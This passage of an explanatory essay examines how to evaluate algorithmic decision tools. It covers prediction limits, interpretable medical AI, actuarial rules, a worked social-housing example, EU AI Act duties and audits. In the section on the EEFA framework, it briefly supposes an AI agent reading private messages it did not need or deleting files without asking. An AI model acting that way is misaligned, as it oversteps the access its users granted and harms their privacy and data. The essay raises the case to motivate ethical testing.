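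In the paper's mathematical model, better prediction is most valuable when an agency can predict almost nothing or is already close to perfect. In between, where most systems operate, a small increase in capacity usually lets the agency reach more of the people who need help than an equal increase in the share of variation its predictions explain. Even perfect prediction can't make up for a lack of places. If 15% of people need help and there is room for 5%, an agency with a perfect model can still help only a third of those in need.

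This analysis assumes that wrongly selecting someone does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice, but not for jail or a fraud investigation, where expanding capacity could harm more people. In Amsterdam, for example, welfare applicants would not have been better off if the city had investigated more of them.

Improving accuracy can also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows mathematically that an agency can make worse choices by waiting for better data, because the people at greatest risk are often the first to lose their homes or leave school. For example, a city might have 20 rent vouchers and 20 households that each face a 50% chance of eviction every year, hidden among many safer ones. If the city acts now on rough predictions, it might reach 12 of these households. If it waits a year and then identifies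 them perfectly, it can reach only about 10, because the rest have already lost their homes.

In the paper's model, waiting is least worthwhile when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. The model leaves out a lot, including how a person's risk changes over time, but the basic problem probably arises wherever agencies try to prevent harm.

### Accurate but opaque medical tools

Many of the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to explain why they gave a particular answer. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should use them anyway if they work better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" if a less accurate model leads to more deaths.

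*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes this argument and replies that accuracy is not the same as better health. Patients benefit only if doctors use a tool well, and experts often reject advice from an algorithm they do not understand, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Doctors may also want a tool for a purpose that does not require high accuracy. One participant in a study of pathologists said a tool for pointing out suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate".

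An invented example shows how the less accurate tool could win. Doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque tool is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases, so they are right in 87.5% overall. A tool they understand is right 90% of the time and they follow it in nine cases out of ten, so they are right in 89%. But if doctors followed the opaque tool in three-quarters of cases, they would be right in about 91% and it would be the better choice. (These figures assume that doctors are no more likely to follow a tool when it is right.)

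London's comparison with drugs also supports requiring more than accuracy. Doctors have good reason to prescribe a drug they do not understand if trials show that patients who take it do better. An opaque AI tool would deserve the same trust after a trial that measured patients' health, but a high score on test images is weaker evidence. Hatherley and colleagues show only that interpretable tools might lead to better health, not that they do. Neither side has established a general rule, so hospitals should compare the tools in practice.

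Choosing between accuracy and interpretability may sometimes be unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can match opaque ones on many tasks, particularly when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. Explaining an opaque model afterwards is less satisfactory, because the explanation only approximates what the model did. For instance, highlighting part of a scan does not show a doctor why that part suggests cancer.

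If an opaque tool were perfect, overriding it would always be a mistake, and London's argument would be very strong in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing. A court is different because it imposes its decisions on people. A defendant like Eric Loomis could accept that a secret formula predicts reoffending correctly and still argue that unemployment is an improper reason for a longer sentence. To argue this, the defendant has to know that the formula uses unemployment. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, which fits this distinction.

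### Statistical rules and human judgement

Refusing to use a system also harms people if the humans who would decide instead make more mistakes. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in a 1954 book comparing clinical judgement with statistical prediction. He concluded that when both had the same information and there were only a few possible outcomes, the statistical method was almost never less accurate.

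Recht (2025) reviews the evidence in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists.

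| Method | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures. They also gave an answer for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

Later research has mostly found the same. A review of 136 comparisons found that mechanical rules were clearly better than human judgement in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Another review, of 48 comparisons, favoured statistical methods in 52% and human judgement in 10%. If a formula is right five percentage points more often than a parole board, a board that refuses to use it will make 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases, and the people affected will rarely know.

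Recht accepts the evidence but argues that Meehl's rules make the result almost inevitable. If 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend, the best single prediction for all of them on the Brier score is 30%, which gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Predicting 50% for everyone would give 0.25. An expert can do better only by telling these prisoners apart, but under Meehl's rules the expert sees only their identical records. When methods are judged by average success on a fixed set of data, the best one is to count what happened to similar people, as a statistical rule does.

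This explains why the formula does better on average, but its advantage still matters. Recht objects that an individual cares more about their own case than about the average. But a prisoner who knew nothing about how either method would treat their case would still have reason to choose the one that makes fewer mistakes.

Recht's stronger points concern what the comparison leaves out. Real experts may notice something that is not in the data. In Meehl's example, a professor almost always goes to the cinema on Fridays, but someone who knows he has broken his leg would expect him to stay home. Populations change, so a rule that nobody updates becomes less accurate. Professionals who always defer to software may lose the skill to notice when it fails. The comparison also works only for questions with a short list of answers, so it can favour a choice between jail and release over a plan to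 help someone find work.

A formula may not need to be complicated to beat a judge. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a simple model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. They also suggest partial lotteries for scarce opportunities such as college places or research grants, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. An institution that uses a lottery openly admits that nobody can predict which qualified applicants will do best. A lottery would be a poor way to decide who goes to jail, because people in similar situations should get similar treatment.

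### Whether a system has to work

A system that harms people because it does not work needs no subtle ethical analysis. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls working properly a "necessary first step" towards protecting people from algorithms. Its examples include Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match, and Davone Jackson, whom a tenant screening tool linked to a false arrest record. Jackson lost the chance of low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year.

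One such failure lasted for years in a widely used hospital tool. In 2017 the health technology company Epic released software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study put the figure at 0.63, according to Wang and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Better explanations or a fairer spread of false alarms would have done little to help the patients the tool missed.

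These failures support the claim that a system must perform well where people rely on it or suffer from its errors. Such a system should also work better than simpler alternatives with the same drawbacks. But a system needs to predict well only if prediction is its job. A fair lottery for school places, for example, can work as the school tells parents it does without predicting anything about the children.

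## The design and evaluation work that ethical standards add

A city deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know more than how well the system predicts. Suppose 10,000 households are waiting for social housing and the city has 1,000 flats to allocate each year. Without a flat, 2,000 of the households will become homeless within a year. Officials rank applicants by points for things such as overcrowding and time on the list, and this gives flats to 400 of the 2,000. A company offers a model that ranks households by risk of homelessness, and says that using it would give flats to 500 of the 2,000.

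| Step | What a performance test checks | What ethical standards add |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build | Whether a model can predict homelessness | Whether the city should rank people this way at all |
| Choosing the target | Errors in predicting the recorded outcome | Whether the record captures what the city cares about |
| Involving applicants | Nothing | What applicants know, and whether they object |
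| Reporting results | Overall precision and recall | Results for each group |
| Testing with staff | The model's ranking | The decisions officials make with it |
| Running a trial | Accuracy on past records | Whether the flats go to people who need them more |
| Handling appeals | Nothing | Whether applicants can get a mistake corrected |
| Monitoring | Whether accuracy falls | Who is harmed, and when the city must stop |

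### Deciding whether to build the tool

The company can use past records to check whether the model's top 1,000 households include 500 that became homeless, which would be a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%. Even a perfect model could not exceed 50% recall, because there are only half as many flats as households at risk. The city might therefore help more people by paying off rent arrears than by improving its ranking.

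In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) object that ethics checklists tend to ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release, which assumes there will be a release. They would first ask whether a model is appropriate in the setting. The housing department would have to explain what the model adds to the points system and whether new points rules would work just as well. Before it sees any results, it should also write down the smallest improvement that would justify the change.

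Most of the evidence for early review comes from projects that went without it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examined a large company's tool for tagging business documents. The company's leaders had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although they had little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it. An early review would probably have saved the company money, but one case cannot show how often early reviews do so.

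### Checking what the tool predicts

A model is valid if it predicts what its designers intend it to predict. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for fairness, because equal error rates on the wrong target are little evidence of fairness. They suggest that developers imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, decide what they would ask it, and compare that question with the data they have.

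The housing department would ask whether a household will suffer serious harm in the next year if it does not get a flat. Its records show only who requested an emergency shelter bed, so they omit people who sleep on friends' sofas or stay with a violent partner because they have nowhere else to go. A model trained on shelter requests would give these people low scores, and a test against the same records would not reveal the error.

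A second problem is that earlier allocations changed the outcomes. In this example, the points system favoured households with a disabled member, and nobody who got a flat became homeless.

| | Disabled member | No disabled member |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 100 | 100 |
| Would become homeless without a flat | 60 | 30 |
| Got a flat | 80 | 0 |
| Became homeless, according to the records | 12 | 30 |

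A model trained on these records would rank the second group as riskier, because flats had protected most of the first group. Coston and colleagues describe the same danger in child protection, where a model that ignores the effect of past investigations will screen out families who would benefit from being investigated.

Developers can instead estimate the risk from the households that did not get a flat. In the first group, 12 of the 20 households without a flat became homeless, which gives the correct risk of 60%. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the officials' choices and the outcome. If officials housed the most desperate families after conversations that nobody wrote down, the remaining 20 would be less likely to become homeless than the group as a whole, and statistical methods could give only a range for the risk.

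It is also useful to check whether the scores predict a related harm. Coston and colleagues cite a test of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with high scores were more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This suggests that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm, although it does not show that the tool improves decisions. The housing department could check whether its scores predict hospital admissions.

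Coston and colleagues sketch an untested questionnaire with hypothetical sample answers, and they say that completing it would not be enough to justify a system. The idea behind it has better support, because changing the target of the American health score removed most of the measured racial gap.

### Involving applicants

Applicants could have told the developers about staying on friends' sofas. They could also have said which flats they would have to refuse because of work or school, and whether they objected to the city predicting their future at all.

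The second pilot by Kim and colleagues assessed a real housing tool that a public agency was testing before use. They interviewed three people who had designed and built it, as well as one leader and three staff who would use it, but nobody who needed housing. One of the staff doubted that such people would understand the interview questions. That is a good reason to rewrite the questions, because otherwise the people with the most at stake have no say in the assessment.

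Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that affected people can spot problems early, but that officials can consult them and still proceed despite their objections. The housing department should therefore decide beforehand what applicants can change. If they can only comment on the model's inputs, they cannot stop the project. A veto would give them that power, but a panel of current applicants might use it to protect people who have waited longest at the expense of newcomers in greater need.

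### Reporting results by group

An overall recall of 25% can hide a large difference:

| | Migrant households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of homelessness | 800 | 1,200 |
| Reached by the tool | 160 | 340 |
| Recall | 20% | 28% |

The dispute over COMPAS shows that the city must also choose which gaps matter most. Gaps in small groups are harder to interpret because they may be due to chance. If the list includes 40 single fathers at risk and the tool reaches six of them instead of the expected ten, a result that low would happen by chance about one time in ten.

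The results also depend on who is in the data. Coston and colleagues cite research on New York police stops that found large gaps in error rates across all residents even when there were none among the people stopped. In lending, data on approved applicants understated the gaps among everyone who applied. A test that covered only households the city had housed could mislead in the same way.

Testing by group requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or disabilities. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, extends this permission to organisations that use AI systems, and mentions bias in tools that score applications for public permits and licences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these organisations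 may use sensitive data only when other data would not work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The housing department could therefore legally use such data to look for a gap like the one in the table, though in most cases it would have no duty to do so.

### Testing the tool with officials and applicants

Officials will not always follow the ranking. If they replace 300 of the model's 1,000 choices and reach 430 households at risk instead of 500, the model's advantage over the points system falls from 100 households to 30. Different officials may also read the same score differently. The city can measure both effects by giving officials real files, showing the ranking for a random half of the files, and comparing the decisions. Researchers made this kind of comparison in real hearings in the Dane County trial and found that the bail tool hardly changed decisions.

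The obvious way to test whether the tool makes applicants better off is a randomised trial. It would divide the waiting list at random, allocate half the flats by points and half with the tool, and count how many households in each group become homeless. If the company is right, 16% will become homeless under the points system and 15% with the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 41,000 households, four times as many as are on the waiting list.

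A better design focuses on the households on which the two methods disagree. Suppose 600 households are in the top 1,000 on both lists. The city gives them flats and draws lots for the other 400 flats among the 800 households that are on only one list. About 200 households from each list will miss out. If the company's claim is correct, roughly 80 of the 200 from the tool's list will become homeless, but only 30 of the 200 from the other list. A gap that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. The lottery also gives the city a fair comparison between similar households with and without flats, which its old records do not.

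Drawing lots is defensible because nobody yet knows which list is better, but the city should tell applicants about the lottery. Without some measure of outcomes, staff may never find out whether their work helps. In the real housing project that Kim and colleagues studied, one staff member wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to get concrete information.

### Explanations and appeals

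A family has nothing to dispute if its letter gives only its position on the housing list, such as number 1,204. A useful letter would include the facts the model used, show which ones mattered most, and name someone who can change the decision. It would also have to arrive in time, since a three-month appeal can't recover a flat that the city let after two weeks.

The Loomis case showed that correcting facts is not enough. A housing applicant might agree that every fact is right but still object that the model counts a past eviction against people whose landlord was at fault.

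The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right does not include having the decision changed. The city can test whether people are able to contest decisions by sending volunteers sample letters that each contain a mistake, then counting how many volunteers notice the mistake and get it corrected. The number of appeals is less informative, because a low number may mean that people are satisfied or that they have given up.

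### Monitoring and the condition for stopping

A model can become less valid after its release. Coston and colleagues write that this can happen when the population changes or when people respond strategically to the model. If a large employer closes, households that used to be safe may fall behind on rent. If advisers learn that requesting a shelter bed moves a family up the list, more families will request one, and the requests will become weaker evidence of need.

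Officials find it hard to abandon a system once they have paid for it and trained staff to use it, so the city should set its conditions for stopping in advance. For example, it could suspend the tool if the tool reaches no more at-risk households than the points system would, or if recall for any large group stays more than ten percentage points below the average for six months. A named official should have the power to suspend it. The city would also need to keep allocating some flats by lottery, because otherwise it could not tell how well the points system would have done.

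In Amsterdam, the official in charge had set a condition for continuing the pilot, and he stopped it when the model failed to meet that condition. By contrast, hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool for years before outside researchers showed how badly it performed. Two cases cannot prove that stopping rules work, but the rules take little effort to set, and they at least require someone to decide whether to continue.

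### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Under the AI Act, tools that help public authorities decide who gets essential public assistance are high-risk. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions housing assistance, so the housing tool would probably count as high-risk. Three of the Act's duties are especially relevant.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The company | Identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, reducing them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
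| Human oversight (Article 14) | The company, in its design | Enabling the people in charge to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The city | Describing, before first use, who will be affected, how the system may harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong |

The city must also assign oversight to competent, trained people. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires the impact assessment from public authorities using high-risk systems and from organisations that assess people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Canada made a similar assessment compulsory for its government agencies in 2019.

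The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed all three duties. For stand-alone systems such as the housing tool, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Papers written before the change still give the earlier dates. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervisory bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

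According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, systems already in use are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that adopted the housing tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without an impact assessment under the Act, although data protection law would still apply.

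A city could comply fully with the Act and still skip much of the work above. The Act does not require a trial that measures outcomes, and the city can complete its impact assessment without speaking to any applicants.

### How audits work in practice

New York City has the best-known audit law for algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

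Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer with an embarrassing audit result has a reason to decide that it does not. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the housing tool offered flats to 8% of migrant households and 10% of others, its ratio would be 0.8. A tool that picked names at random would score close to 1, so an employer can pass this test with a tool that does not work.

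Kim and colleagues propose a broader check called assurance. An audit usually examines a finished system's results, whereas assurance also covers how people built the system and starts while they can still change it. Outside experts interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

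The two pilots are encouraging but limited. In the interviews, the researchers found real problems, including the unwanted document tool, and most of the six experts who commented on the method thought it was sound. But the researchers tested only the interviews, because they did not collect the data, performance results or documents that the method also calls for. They also did not check whether either organisation improved afterwards. Still, most such tools have less evidence behind them. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds had no evidence that they were usable or effective.

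Outside assurance may attract few volunteers. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it. Others mentioned the time and money involved. Organisations that expect a bad grade have a reason to refuse, so a voluntary scheme would probably attract those that need it least.

Even honest reports can mislead people who use them for the wrong purpose. The city might receive 90 housing appeals a year while a neighbouring city with a rival tool receives 30. If the city considered 10,000 households and its neighbour 2,000, the neighbour has the higher appeal rate, at 1.5% compared with 0.9%. The neighbour may also explain its appeals process better, in which case even the rates do not show which tool makes more mistakes.

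*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about driverless cars. California collected reports of how often test cars needed a human to take over, but the companies drove in different places and conditions. Federal crash reports do not include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes. A study of 7.14 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars was more informative because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. However, it depended on Waymo's own data and involvement, and the organisation best able to evaluate a system often has the most to gain from a good result.

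Their remedy is an "evaluation contract". Before looking at any data, evaluators state the claim they want to test, how they will measure it, how many opportunities for failure there were, which conditions the claim covers, and who controls the records. This is sensible, particularly because a city that does not record such facts from the start may be unable to recover them later. But Lin and colleagues have not tried out their proposal.

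### Whether ethics can be benchmarked

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. An ethics benchmark would be quicker than a trial or an audit, and the city could simply buy the tool with the highest score.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that it is impossible to benchmark how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers disagree about whether there are objective moral facts. Some researchers use moral dilemmas as test questions, such as whether a driverless car should swerve and kill its passenger to save five pedestrians. But philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so there is no agreed answer to score against.

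Survey data do not show which choices are ethical. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare. A car that followed their choices would match average opinion, but average opinion could be wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if moral facts exist, no benchmark could cover all the rare situations in which a system might do serious harm. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because developers then have to say whose values they mean.

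The argument is persuasive against any claim that a high score makes a system "ethical". If the housing tool must choose between a family with a sick child in a damp flat and a man sleeping rough, an answer key would only hide a priority that elected councillors should set openly. The argument is weaker against narrower tests, such as whether the tool ignores wheelchair users. The city can check this without settling whether moral facts exist, because the law already forbids such discrimination. Rare situations are a problem for all safety testing, and they are a reason to be modest about what a score proves but not to stop testing.

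Two proposals from 2026 try to make ethical testing practical. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, are concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing someone's email. An agent might complete 95% of its tasks while reading private messages it did not need or deleting files without asking. Their framework covers five dimensions, and raters give an agent 0, 1 or 2 on four or five criteria in each. The dimension's score (D) is 10 times the points earned divided by the points available, and the overall score is a weighted sum:

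E = 0.25 × D(autonomy) + 0.25 × D(harm) + 0.20 × D(transparency) + 0.15 × D(privacy) + 0.15 × D(accountability)

The criteria are useful because they are concrete, but the total score can mislead. An agent that failed every privacy criterion and did everything else perfectly would score 8.5 out of 10. One with small lapses in every dimension, scoring 8 for transparency and 7.5 for the rest, would get only 7.6. Pallikala and Hariprasad say that evaluators should report the evidence along with the score, and argue that a well-specified rubric can make ethical ratings reliable. It may, but raters can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. The framework has not yet been tested, though trials on twelve benchmarks and three agents are planned.

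*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for revealing test cases instead of giving a final score. The method separates measurable results, such as cost, from a stakeholder's judgement of those results. It simulates pairs of situations, collects a judgement of which outcome is preferable, and uses it to choose the next pair. For the housing tool, it could search imaginary waiting lists for those on which the ranking does worst by the council's own priorities.

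Parashar and colleagues tried the method on simulated power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, where it found up to twice as many of the most relevant cases as other methods. But the language model GPT-4o mostly stood in for the stakeholders, following written instructions. In the power grid test, it was instructed to put underserved areas first and cost second. The results therefore show that the method can learn a preference that someone has already stated. The researchers take no position on whether any such preference is right. This avoids much of the philosophical objection, but the city must still decide which preference is right, which is the hardest question.

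### Cost and box-ticking

Some of this work takes little time. The interviews in the assurance pilots took one to two hours each, and discussing the oracle question might take an afternoon. The lottery and the follow-up of applicants would cost much more. If all the extra work on the housing tool cost €200,000 and the tool kept 100 more households in their homes every year, the cost would be €2,000 per household in the first year and less after that. If the work showed that the tool was no better than the points system, the city would avoid a pointless change.

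Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations with little money should concentrate on the earliest stage, when problems are cheapest to fix and people still remember why they made their choices. Three successive teams had worked on the real housing tool, and one staff member struggled to recall the early stages. The effort should also match the stakes, so a model that sorts photographs of broken boilers for the repairs team doesn't need a lottery.

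The criticism that assessments become box-ticking is harder to answer. Coston and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions discourage discussion, and Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance to look responsible without changing anything. The Digital Omnibus may add to this risk. It requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment, possibly with an automated tool, and allows organisations to reuse parts of their data protection assessment. This reasonably avoids duplicate work, but it also makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about the particular system.

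Open questions and published answers would help, because applicants and journalists could challenge weak responses. Reviewers also need the power to reject proposals. If the city's review panel has approved all of the last 40 proposals without changes, it is probably a formality, though the proposals may all have been good.
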